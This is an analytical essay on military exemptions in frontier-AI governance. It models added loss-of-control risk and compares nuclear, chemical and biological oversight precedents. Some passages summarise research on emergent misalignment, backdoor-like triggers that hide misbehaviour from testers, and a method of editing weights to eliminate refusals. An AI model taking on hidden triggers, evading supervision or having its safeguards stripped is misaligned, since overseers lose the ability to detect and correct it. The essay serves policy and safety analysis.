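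The UN handles military AI separately. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI and asking for governments' views, but it did not limit training or provide for inspectors. Diplomats in Geneva have also discussed lethal autonomous weapons for years, but in November 2026 Secretary-General Guterres was still asking governments to start negotiating a binding treaty on them.

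The UN chief warned the Council that "the line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He applied this warning to targeting and decisions to kill. His call for common baselines for frontier AI systems could also cover an army's training run, but he referred to companies when he spoke of holding builders accountable.

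The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, is voluntary. Its signatories include six countries and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA considers the call too weak.

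The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), reproduced by Government.nl, opens by saying that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. That passage refers to protecting "citizens, businesses and institutions" and doesn't mention armed forces. The signatories also promise shutdown mechanisms, which may be hard to reconcile with the rule in Trump's NSPM-11 against suppliers disabling military systems. If the supplier controls the shutdown mechanism, the promise may not cover the models that these companies have put on the Pentagon's networks.

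### The plans against the four questions

| Plan | Whom does it bind? | What triggers it? | Who may inspect? | What happens to a violator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's federal blueprint | Companies | Public release, plus periodic assessments of top developers | CAISI and certified outside assessors | Disclosure and possible liability; CAISI can't block a release |
| Anthropic's framework | Companies | Deployment | Government-run testing regime | The government can block or reverse the deployment |
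| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | Member states, but mainly through their cloud providers | Training above a cap, suggested at 10^24 operations | Member states check one another | Export controls on chips and chip-making equipment |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | States and everyone in their jurisdiction, including militaries | Training above 10^22 operations needs approval; above 10^24 is banned | US and Chinese inspectors and a joint technical body, with lighter checks at sensitive sites | Loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes |
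| "Manhattan Project" recommendation | Nobody | Funding by Congress | No outside inspector | No penalty |

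## How much could military attempts add to the risk?

Most plans for consolidating frontier AI exclude military projects or trust the strongest governments to restrain their own. How serious that flaw is depends on how much danger a military project would add once a regime had closed or merged the civilian ones.

The argument that it could add a lot has four premises:

1. Some AI projects would be critical attempts, so nobody could correct a failure afterwards.
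2. A consolidation regime with the usual national-security exemption would limit civilian developers but not military ones.
3. At least one government would use the exemption to make a critical attempt of its own.
4. The military attempt could fail even if the civilian one succeeded.

If all four are true, the exemption creates a protected channel, and the total risk is higher than the number of licensed projects suggests.

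Premise 2 can be checked against legal texts, and it holds for most of them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make it false, because it binds ministries as well as companies. Yudkowsky and Carlsmith still disagree about Premise 1. Carlsmith's safeguard is a world strong enough to resist any single AI. An exemption would make that harder to maintain, since civilian AI would stay under a cap while military AI kept growing.

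### Counting attempts

If N attempts each fail independently with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 5%, the risk is 5% with one attempt and about 40% with ten. This is the simple argument for consolidating attempts. The failure rates here and below are invented for illustration, because nobody knows the real ones.

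| Projects that go ahead | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| Ten civilian projects at 5% each | 40% |
| One civilian project at 5% | 5% |
| One civilian and one military project, both at 5% | 9.75% |
| One civilian project at 5% and three military projects at 10% each | 31% |
| One civilian project at 5% and five military projects at 10% each | 44% |

A single military attempt nearly doubles the risk that remains under the regime. With three riskier attempts, at 10% each, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9^3, or about 31%. A regime that closed nine of the ten civilian projects would then have removed only about a quarter of the original risk. With five, the risk would be higher than with no regime, provided those five projects wouldn't have happened without it.

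### Failures that go together

AI projects aren't independent, because they share published methods, staff, suppliers and sometimes the model itself. Let r be the chance that the military attempt fails although the civilian one succeeded. The total risk from the two is then p + (1 − p)r. If p and r are both 5%, the total is 9.75% again, but if r is only 0.5%, it is about 5.5%. A military copy of a model that has already proved safe would have a low r, so it would add little risk.

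Some evidence suggests that different language models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Models of GPT-4o's generation are old now, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models with the same developer or base architecture.

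For two projects with the same failure rate, r equals p(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If losses of control were as correlated as those forecasting errors, r would be about 1.2% and the total risk about 6.1%. That assumption is very uncertain, because getting a forecast wrong is very different from escaping human control, and nobody has measured how correlated losses of control are across projects.

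The overlap also shrinks as models become more different. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten families of benchmarks. Their score for how often two models gave the same wrong answer, corrected for chance, fell from 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns to 0.086 for the least similar. They see diversity as a protection because one model can catch another's mistake, but it adds to the risk in critical attempts, where a single failure is enough. A military model trained differently, on secret data, would be less likely to repeat the civilian model's failures, but people could also infer less about it from the civilian model's success.

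If failures are correlated, both the risk added by military attempts and the benefit of consolidation are smaller. If ten companies would all make the same mistake, closing nine of them reduces the risk by much less than the 35 percentage points in the table.

### When a military copy is no longer a copy

Premise 4 is weakest when an army uses the same model as the public. The Pentagon approved its version of ChatGPT only after months of security testing (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). By then, the public had been running into ChatGPT's faults for years. Connecting such a model to military networks could still cause trouble, but r would be small.

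The risk would rise if the army trained the model further. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark paper, reviews evidence that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can also cause "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, leads it to misbehave in unrelated situations. Countermeasures reduce the problem without removing it. Some only hide it, so the model passes standard tests but misbehaves when a particular context triggers it. If the trigger occurred only in classified work, civilian testers would never see the misbehavior.

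The evidence doesn't quite support the conclusion that training a model for attack makes it treacherous. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control from the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. In the newer paper, suppressing one pattern of internal activity throughout the harmful training cut the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. An army that taught a model to break into enemy networks might do less damage to its character than feared if the training data made the lawful purpose plain. But the paper also found that spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects made the misbehaviour worse, and military work covers many subjects.

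Some military researchers complain that safety training makes models useless to soldiers, and they want to go further than adapting a civilian model. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a military benchmark, counts every refusal as a failure. Some models refused questions about when a unit may fire because words such as "engage" or "hostile intent" appeared to set off their violence filters. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stopgap, editing the weights to suppress refusals. In a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, this cut refusals by 66.5 percentage points and lowered performance on military tasks by about 2% on average. The paper's long-term solution is a military model designed "from the ground up", with no safety data in the stages after pre-training.

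A model that doesn't refuse soldiers' questions may still stay under human control. But developers teach much of a model's good behaviour in the later stages of training, so an army that redid those stages could no longer rely on the civilian model's safety record.

The military project also couldn't rely on that record if it built a more powerful system. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the first AGI might be safe enough, with dangerous misalignment appearing only in a more powerful successor. If the civilian project stopped at a cap and the military one went past it, r could be larger than p.

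### Secrecy, urgency and security

The people who run a classified project would have fewer colleagues to tell them they were wrong. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that a secret AGI project would leave a few dozen people to judge whether the latest models were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of leaders to decide which warnings to take seriously. Officials would hesitate to bring in outside experts because any of them could leak information. The essay compares this with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, then calculated that it was safe. The author expects equally serious arguments inside an AGI project, but thinks they would be much harder to settle by calculation.

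The essay is mostly about companies that let a few White House officials into the secret, but its reasoning fits a classified laboratory even better. Its author used to think that openness would only make the race worse, but now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway. The Manhattan Project's leaders kept the bomb secret from Congress but not from Soviet spies, so secrecy can keep out reviewers without keeping out the enemy. The essay estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to checking the safety arguments. That range is a guess, but it is hard to dispute that openness would bring more. Secrecy isn't limited to the military, though, since the White House's framework for civilian models is also hidden.

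The other worry is that the military would rush. In January the Department of War (2026), as the government now calls the Pentagon, issued the AI strategy behind its "any lawful use" contracts. In it, Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth was writing about getting models to troops, not about training models, and he may not have meant "alignment" in the sense AI researchers do. NSPM-11, issued five months later, requires AI to be controllable. Still, a department with this attitude seems unlikely to spend an extra year on checks while a rival is catching up.

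On the other hand, armies guard things well. Forethought expects a single project close to the US government to get the highest levels of government security, although such a project might also attract earlier and more serious attacks. Good security reduces the number of attempts, because anyone who steals a model's weights can start an attempt of their own. An unreleased model also can't help criminals or terrorists unless someone steals it.

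A chain of command helps too, because one officer can order a stop and everyone below has to obey. Armies can also use AI cautiously. In Scientific American, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, described the Pentagon's use of Claude as closer to a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. The model appeared only in tightly controlled parts of the classified network and couldn't launch anything. This may change, because Hegseth's strategy includes a project to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to striking targets.

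These advantages mostly protect against theft and misuse. If the danger comes from the model itself, guards don't help much, and an officer can order a stop only after someone has noticed the problem. For loss of control, a secret and hurried military attempt looks riskier than a supervised civilian one, though nobody has the data to show by how much.

An extra civilian project might do some good. Forethought points out that competitors scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. A classified project would do very little of this, so it would add risk with hardly any of these benefits.

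### Armies buy their models

The sceptics' best argument is against premise 3. Armed forces buy frontier models rather than build them. If a regime left only one licensed project, they would have to buy from it too, so consolidating the companies would also consolidate military attempts.

Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the US military is "by and large renting access" to AI. They trace this to the late 1970s, when the government began to give up its own capacity to develop weapons and maintain systems. Palantir owns Maven, although the government paid to develop it.

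The dispute with Anthropic shows how much the Pentagon depends on commercial AI developers. In February a defence official said of Anthropic that "we need them and we need them now", according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Insiders thought rivals might take months to come close to Claude for warfare, Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reported. The dispute gave the Pentagon a strong reason to train a frontier model of its own. Instead, the department's AI chief said in March that it was pursuing several other language models, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

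Hegseth's strategy is based on the same arrangement. It requires officials to get vendors' latest models to the troops within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for future purchases. This target implies that the department isn't planning to overtake public models.

Even companies that specialize in military AI mostly build on other developers' models. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) quotes Sherman Williams, who invests in such companies, as saying they "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI". They adapt open models to run in classified settings or on a battlefield with no connection to the cloud. Smack Technologies, which calls itself a "frontier lab for national security", had raised $32 million, less than 0.5% of the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus supercomputer.

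If q is the chance that a government makes a critical attempt of its own, the total risk is p + (1 − p)qr. With p at 5%, r at 10% and q at 20%, the possibility of a military attempt adds only about two percentage points, bringing the total to 6.9%.

### What consolidation would change

The sceptic's evidence comes from a world with several competing suppliers. When the Pentagon lost Anthropic, it could turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI. Under a regime with one licensed project, it would have no alternative supplier.

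A consolidation regime would make the Pentagon dependent on a single supplier by design, and an exemption would let it avoid that. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake whether or not there was a dispute with Anthropic, Vincent reported. According to Defense One, the worry began after the raid that captured Venezuela's president, when Anthropic asked Palantir whether Anthropic's models had been involved. Michael called this "a whoa moment for the whole leadership at the Pentagon".

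The regime would also free up researchers and chips, which a state project lacks. Researchers who could no longer train frontier models in civilian laboratories could still do so for the state, and in his strategy Hegseth tells the whole department to use special hiring and pay powers for AI staff. Companies would own huge numbers of chips that they couldn't use for new frontier training, and would have a strong incentive to rent them to a customer who could. Buying and hiring on this scale would otherwise take the US government a year or two. If all this raised q from one in five to four in five, the total risk in the example would rise from 6.9% to 12.6%.

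A government might be able to force a company to adapt its AI for military use. In February Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the basis of Biden's reporting rule, to make Anthropic tailor its model to military needs. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that whether the Act allows this depends on exactly what the government demands, and that its ambiguities "cut both ways".

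In *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts the most dramatic version of the shift, in which the leading laboratories "voluntarily" merge, the US government takes charge, and Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* (2025) makes the milder prediction that governments may restrict the movement of AI researchers and research to gain a military advantage. No country has yet closed its civilian frontier projects, so there is no direct evidence of where their researchers would go.

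Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is the nearest thing to a test of whether staff opposition can stop a military AI project. Toh and Mullins recount that thousands of employees protested against the project, and Google gave it up in 2018. So defence funding doesn't guarantee that staff will cooperate. But Palantir soon took over the contract and the work continued, which suggests that reluctant researchers would slow a military project but not stop it.

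Toh and Mullins have a different reason for wanting the government to rebuild its capacity to develop and oversee key parts of its AI systems. They want private firms to have less influence over how the country fights. Their proposal mainly concerns military data and doesn't call for a state frontier model. It is reasonable, but the engineers it would bring into government would also make an exempt training run easier to staff.

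Both sides could accept that no army is training a frontier model today. Their disagreement over premise 3 is about whether that would still be true after the civilian projects closed. Those who think military copies are harmless are disputing premise 4, and they have a good case as long as the army doesn't change the model much.

Much of the dispute over premise 3 depends on whether the exemption covers contractors. If a company may train past the cap for an army, the army's dependence on companies is no safeguard, because the same engineers could keep using the same chips under a defence contract. The EU's exclusion already covers defence suppliers as well as ministries, at least for AI systems. If the cap applied to companies regardless of the customer, a government that wanted to exceed it would have to hire the staff and run the machines itself, which would take longer and be easier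 to notice.

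## How did nuclear, chemical and biological rules treat the military, and what could AI rules copy?

A compute cap that bound defence contractors would still not cover work that an army or a weapons laboratory does with its own staff and machines. Diplomats and legislators have faced the same problem with nuclear, chemical and biological work and handled it in very different ways. American nuclear weapons plants regulated themselves for decades, while the US Army's anthrax laboratories have to let in civilian inspectors.

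### Submarine fuel

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear powers. Its other members promise not to build nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Those checks cover only peaceful activities, and the treaty doesn't forbid nuclear-powered submarines. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard inspection agreement of 1972 (INFCIRC/153) therefore contains a military exemption.

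Paragraph 14 lets a country withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a non-explosive military use. The country must tell the agency about the activity and confirm that it hasn't already promised to keep the material for peaceful use. The country and the agency then agree, as far as possible, when inspections will stop and restart. While the material is uninspected, the country must keep the agency informed of its total quantity and composition. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has no say over the military activity and receives no classified information about it.

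The nuclear safeguards exemption for submarine fuel is much narrower than the EU AI Act's military exclusion, which requires no notice or reporting of totals. It is still worrying because American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. A single reactor core probably holds hundreds of kilograms, and the IAEA assumes that 25 kilograms could be enough for a bomb.

For half a century no country used paragraph 14. Canada planned nuclear submarines in 1987 but soon dropped the idea. In September 2021, Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a pact under which Australia will replace its six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones. InDepthNews, which is critical of the deal, says the three partners at first gave themselves the authority to set the standard for the exemption and relented only under sustained international criticism.

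A separate agreement among the partners, in force since January 2025, makes the exemption harder to abuse. According to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, Britain and the United States can't transfer any nuclear material until Australia has a paragraph 14 arrangement in place. In *Agenda item 11*, the Australian diplomat Mathew Fox (2026) told the IAEA's board in June that Australia and the agency were still negotiating one. Inspectors had meanwhile visited relevant sites and taken environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work. Fox also promised that the agency would be able to confirm, at every stage of a submarine's life, that Australia had not diverted any declared material, which paragraph 14 on its own doesn't guarantee.

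China objects to the deal at every regular board meeting. The partners reply, in the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), that any country may negotiate such arrangements with the agency in confidence, and that the result will go to the board "for appropriate action". That phrase leaves open whether the board would approve the arrangement or just take note of it.

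Brazil is also negotiating terms for a submarine, and in September 2026 South Korea formally asked to start talks, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). South Korea hopes to launch its first nuclear submarine in the mid-2030s. More than five years after AUKUS, the exemption has produced a lot of paperwork and some extra inspections, but nobody yet knows how well inspectors can keep track of fuel sealed inside a reactor at sea.

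The biggest gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty is that the five recognised nuclear powers never had to open their military programmes to inspection, so the strictest rules apply to the countries that were furthest from a bomb. An AI treaty that copied this pattern would restrain every country except the United States and China.

### Plants that regulated themselves

Civilian nuclear power stations in the United States need a licence from an independent agency, but nuclear weapons plants have never needed one. The Energy Department and its predecessors ran the weapons plants and also set and enforced their safety rules.

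Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium from 1944, including the plutonium in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. In December 1949 its operators released radioactive iodine into the air as an experiment, and the people living downwind learned of it only in 1986. By 1991 the site's underground tanks held almost 57 million gallons of high-level radioactive waste, according to testimony by Congress's auditors, GAO's *Managing the Environmental Cleanup of DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1991). The Spokesman-Review's *'Highly disrespectful.' White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* (2026) still calls Hanford the most contaminated site in the Western Hemisphere.

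Rocky Flats, near Denver, shaped plutonium into weapon parts. Plutonium shavings can catch fire by themselves, and major fires in 1957 and 1969 sent some of the metal over populated areas. More escaped when waste barrels leaked and the wind picked up the contaminated soil. In June 1989 the FBI raided the plant for evidence of environmental crimes, and production stopped that autumn. The contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million. The Energy Department also tried to turn low-level waste into solid blocks of "pondcrete" for burial, but some never hardened. GAO (1991) used the programme to show how badly the department managed even easy tasks.

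GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1995) found that the government paid little attention to the environmental consequences of making nuclear weapons from the 1940s to the late 1980s, and put the cost of cleaning up at as much as $1 trillion. Pollution law had not helped much. *Complex Cleanup* (1991), from the Office of Technology Assessment, observed that it had focused on private industry until the late 1980s. AI law now treats the military in much the same way.

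The record doesn't prove that a civilian regulator would have prevented the damage, since private chemical companies also polluted a good deal in those decades. But at the weapons plants, secrecy and production targets both made damage more likely, and nobody outside the department had the authority to object.

### A board that can only advise

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and the Board has about 110 staff. It reviews designs and operations at the Energy Department's defence nuclear sites and can subpoena witnesses and documents. The department must give it "prompt and unfettered access".

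The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can't give orders, and a source quoted in The Spokesman-Review described it as operating "with the power of persuasion". Under the U.S. Code, it advises the Energy Secretary, who remains both "operator and regulator" of the plants, and nothing it does may delay construction of a new one. The safety of the weapons themselves is outside its functions. Under the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), the Secretary can reject a recommendation. If the Board reaffirms it, the Secretary makes the final decision and must explain it to Congress. If the danger is imminent or severe, the recommendation goes to the president, who decides. Unclassified recommendations are public.

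Congress considered going further. In 1997 it ordered the Board to compare its own work with full outside regulation, including by the agency that licenses civilian reactors, but the Secretary kept both roles.

The arrangement worked tolerably well for most of three decades because the department usually cooperated, but it then broke down within about eighteen months. Congress had barred members from serving past their terms in most cases, as GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes, so seats stayed empty after terms ended. The Board had two members for most of 2025 and one from October. Without a quorum it can't issue formal recommendations or hold hearings, which makes it harder to persuade the department. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, reports that one of the Board's last acts was to criticise the safety analysis of a plutonium plant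 at Los Alamos for relying partly on assumptions nobody could verify.

In January 2026 the board's remaining member, Patricia Lee (2026), told Congress about a planned underground laboratory in Nevada. The NNSA, the department's weapons agency, wanted to exempt the laboratory from some fire-safety requirements, although its own experts had concluded that the exemption wasn't technically justifiable. Board staff tried for five months to discuss the exemption, and NNSA leaders conditionally approved it while the staff were waiting.

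By July the dispute was much worse. Lee (2026) listed eight explicit refusals in six months and called the access problems the most significant in the Board's history. The NNSA had stopped letting Board staff join a regular safety call, and had blacked out parts of reports that staff used to read in full. The Board couldn't finish a review of the testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray electricity at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads. Officials justified some refusals by saying the documents covered non-defence facilities or decisions not yet final. They may have been right about some of them, but the agency was still deciding what the Board needed to know.

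The Board has since stopped posting its routine site reports while the department reviews them for sensitive content, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The White House asked Congress for a slightly larger Board budget of $45 million, but the president had nominated nobody to fill the Board's seats. In late November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

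### Chemical weapons: inspectors at the gate

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, binds governments first. Each member promises "never under any circumstances" to develop or possess chemical weapons, with no general exclusion for armies. A country may still make small amounts of nerve agent, up to a tonne in total, to test gas masks and antidotes, but it must declare the work and accept inspections.

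Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, including a military base. The treaty doesn't allow the inspected country to refuse. Only the Executive Council of the OPCW, the convention's inspectorate, can stop the request, by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

A procedure called managed access makes inspections tolerable to armies. The inspected country can remove secret papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking for banned substances. It can let inspectors choose a random sample of rooms instead of seeing all of them. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden part doesn't break the rules.

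The convention's routine procedures have worked well for declared weapons. In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. Undeclared weapons have been harder to deal with. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, but in 2018 somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a Soviet-developed nerve agent. Britain blamed the Russian state but didn't ask for a challenge inspection. No member is known to have ever requested one, partly because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

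Domestic law can also undo a treaty's promise to cover the military. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers the Pentagon without exception, but the 1998 US act that implements it lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

### Anthrax by courier

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also binds governments but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian president admitted the military's role only in 1992.

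American laboratories work under stricter domestic rules. Anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens, called select agents, must register with federal health or agriculture officials, have the FBI check their staff and accept inspections. These rules also apply to military laboratories.

These rules didn't stop the Army from shipping live anthrax around the world. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, used to kill anthrax spores with radiation and send them to other laboratories for work on detectors. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found that a supposedly dead sample could still grow. The Pentagon's review found that Dugway's staff had tested too little of each batch, often too soon after irradiation, and so had missed surviving spores for more than ten years. By the end of the investigation, the number of affected laboratories had reached nearly 200, in all 50 states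 and several foreign countries, though nobody fell ill.

The biological rules stopped applying to a sample once the laboratory declared it dead, and no outsider checked the declaration. Regulators tightened the requirements for killing and testing samples in 2017. An AI rule would have the same gap if it let a defence agency certify for itself that a model was harmless or below the rule's threshold.

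Civilian inspectors have also stopped military work. In July 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal health agency, suspended research on select agents at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the Army's main biodefence laboratory, because of problems that included its system for decontaminating waste water. The CDC cited national security when it declined to publish details. Some work resumed that November and the rest by the following spring. The suspension delayed the Army's research by months, but it is not known to have exposed any secrets.

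### Counting compute without seeing the model

An AI version of paragraph 14 would reveal the least information. Before any large training run, an agency would tell a cleared civilian office the planned number of computing operations, the dates and who controls the weights. Afterwards, it would report the actual number of operations. It wouldn't describe the training data, the purpose or what the model could do. Biden's executive order, since revoked, required companies to report more than this.

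The office could check the totals much as IAEA inspectors do when they compare a plant's records with their own measurements and state how much material is unaccounted for. For AI, it would track chip time instead of material. Suppose a secret site has 10,000 H100 chips, each of which achieves about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second in real training. In 30 days the site can perform at most about 8.6 × 10^24 operations. If the accounts are accurate to within 5%, the agency could hide about 4.3 × 10^23 operations a month. At that rate it would need 19 years to reach 10^26, but little more than two months to reach 10^24, the cap in some of the stricter treaty proposals. At a site with a million chips, a hidden run could reach 10^26 in the same time. The method therefore works best for high thresholds and smaller sites.

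Defence officials would object that the totals are themselves secret, because they would show a rival how much computing each programme has and roughly how strong its models might be. A single table covering every programme would also be a valuable target for spies. The agencies could address these concerns by reporting in broad bands, such as between 10^25 and 10^26, and by keeping the table in one secure room. Congress's intelligence committees already receive secrets at least as sensitive, and a rival's satellites would probably notice any site big enough to matter.

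A bigger weakness is that a compute total doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, since a small training run can make a strong existing model much more capable. The office could use the totals only to decide where to look.

### Inspectors with clearances

Finding out more requires on-site inspection. A cleared inspectorate would consist of people with security clearances who don't work for the agency they inspect. They would read the training plan before a large run, check the logs during the run, and test the model themselves before the agency connected it to anything important.

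Inspectors could do much of this without seeing the most sensitive material. INFCIRC/153 lets a country keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises for the International Atomic Energy Agency to examine there. Managed access suggests a similar division for AI. An inspector needs to know how much training a model got, which tools it can use, whether it has tried to evade its overseers, and who can switch it off, but doesn't need to read the intercepted phone calls the model learned from.

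Even so, the inspectors would learn what the model can do, perhaps including which enemy networks it can break into. Security agencies would rightly object that every extra clearance is another possible leak, but the Pentagon already shares classified networks with engineers from the AI companies, so a few dozen more people would add little risk.

Finding inspectors who understand frontier training is harder, because most people with that expertise work for the developers or for the security agencies that the inspectorate would watch. Congress could let an inspectorate pay competitive salaries and borrow staff, including from the National Security Agency, as long as the borrowed staff answered to someone outside the Pentagon while they served. Inspectors would also need a rule about what happens after a bad finding. Without one, they would record the danger while the training run continued.

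### A better safety board

Congress could instead put oversight inside the defence system, as it did in 1988. An AI safety board would have a few members with security clearances, a technical staff, and the right to review any large military training run. The security agencies would like this option most, since nothing would have to leave classified channels.

The nuclear board's recent history suggests how an AI board should differ. Members should stay until successors arrive, so that a president can't disable the board by failing to replace them. Refusing access should carry an automatic penalty, such as a freeze on the project's funding, because a letter to Congress has so far achieved little. The board's remit should also include the model itself, which poses the main risk to the public at a datacentre. The nuclear board's remit leaves out the weapons, but at a plutonium plant the main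 risk to the public comes from the plant.

Most important, the board should be able to pause a run until the president decides in writing whether it may continue. The board wouldn't have a veto, because the president would make the final decision, though the Pentagon would probably object, as it did to Anthropic, that unelected people shouldn't have a veto over defence. The nuclear law already sends imminent dangers to the president. The only additions would be that work stops while he decides and that the congressional committees learn his answer.

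A board inside a department depends on that department's goodwill. The department that has been shutting out the nuclear board also runs the Genesis Mission, and its weapons agency asked industry about "self-improving" AI models. A new board there would start out dealing with the same officials.

### The same rules, a different regulator

The Fort Detrick case suggests a simpler approach, which is to hold military work to civilian standards and change only who enforces them, if even that is necessary. Britain's defence ministry has a similar policy for health and safety. Where the law exempts it, its own arrangements should be at least as good as the law's, so far as reasonably practicable. Australia set up a separate regulator for the safety of its nuclear submarines in 2025. The FRONTIER Act's deferral clause would do something similar for contractors' reports.

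Regulators have to be truly separate from the agencies they oversee. High Country News' *workers need protection* reported that in the early 1990s the Energy Department was the only federal agency exempt from the national workplace safety regulator. The department was supposed to enforce the same standards on itself, but it put production first.

A regulator of this kind would see test results and security plans but wouldn't have to publish them. Military rules could copy only the civilian rules about losing control of a model: protecting the weights, testing whether the model evades supervision, and deciding in advance which results would halt training. These rules don't depend on what the model is for. That would answer the defence objection that civilian standards don't fit, for example because a rule against helping users attack computer networks makes no sense for a unit whose job is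 to attack them.

Some projects might still need an exception, and American waste law offers a good model. Federal sites must obey that law, and since 1992 regulators have been able to fine them. The president may exempt a site if doing so is in the country's "paramount interest", but only for a year at a time, and must tell Congress. Presidents have renewed such an exemption every year since 1995 for the secret Air Force base near Groom Lake in Nevada (Area 51). The exemption can therefore protect even a very secret site, though renewing it can become routine. It is still better than a permanent exemption because one named person has to take responsibility for each project every year.

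### Limits that inspectors can check from outside

All these options are domestic, and none of them would reassure a rival government. To do that, states would need a treaty with limits that inspectors could verify by checking chips and datacentres, the method the stricter consolidation plans rely on.

AI rules could require governments to declare where their advanced chips are. Inspectors would count the chips, read power meters, and check how the chips are connected. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data over very fast links, so a site without those links is poorly suited to one. Inspectors can check the cabling without reading any code. The country could cover screens and shut down classified work during the visit, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

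Inspections would reveal the location and size of secret datacentres, which are targets in a war. Officials would also worry, with reason, that a foreign inspector might plant a listening device. But the United States and Russia accepted comparable risks for missiles because both judged that knowing the other's numbers was worth it. Under the New START treaty, in force from 2011, each could make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases, and the hosts covered the warheads while inspectors counted them. The arrangement depended on both governments wanting it, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

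The chemical precedent suggests that AI inspections should be routine, and some of them random, because a right to inspect deters very little if nobody dares to use it. It also suggests that the national law carrying out the treaty shouldn't let the president refuse inspections.

### Where the comparison fails

Inspectors could watch workers burn 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, but they could not confirm that every copy of an AI model had been deleted, because its weights fit on a few disks and anyone with access can copy them in hours. Limits on AI therefore have to take effect before or during training, since once a military model exists, copies might already be in several places.

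AI also needs no rare material. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to produce and leaves particles that a swab can pick up years later, whereas a chip keeps no trace of last month's training run. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium because only a few companies can make them, but companies own millions of them for ordinary business, and training doesn't use them up. A bomb still takes about as much uranium as it did in 1972, but better methods let the same chips train a stronger model every year, so any threshold written into a treaty will become outdated.

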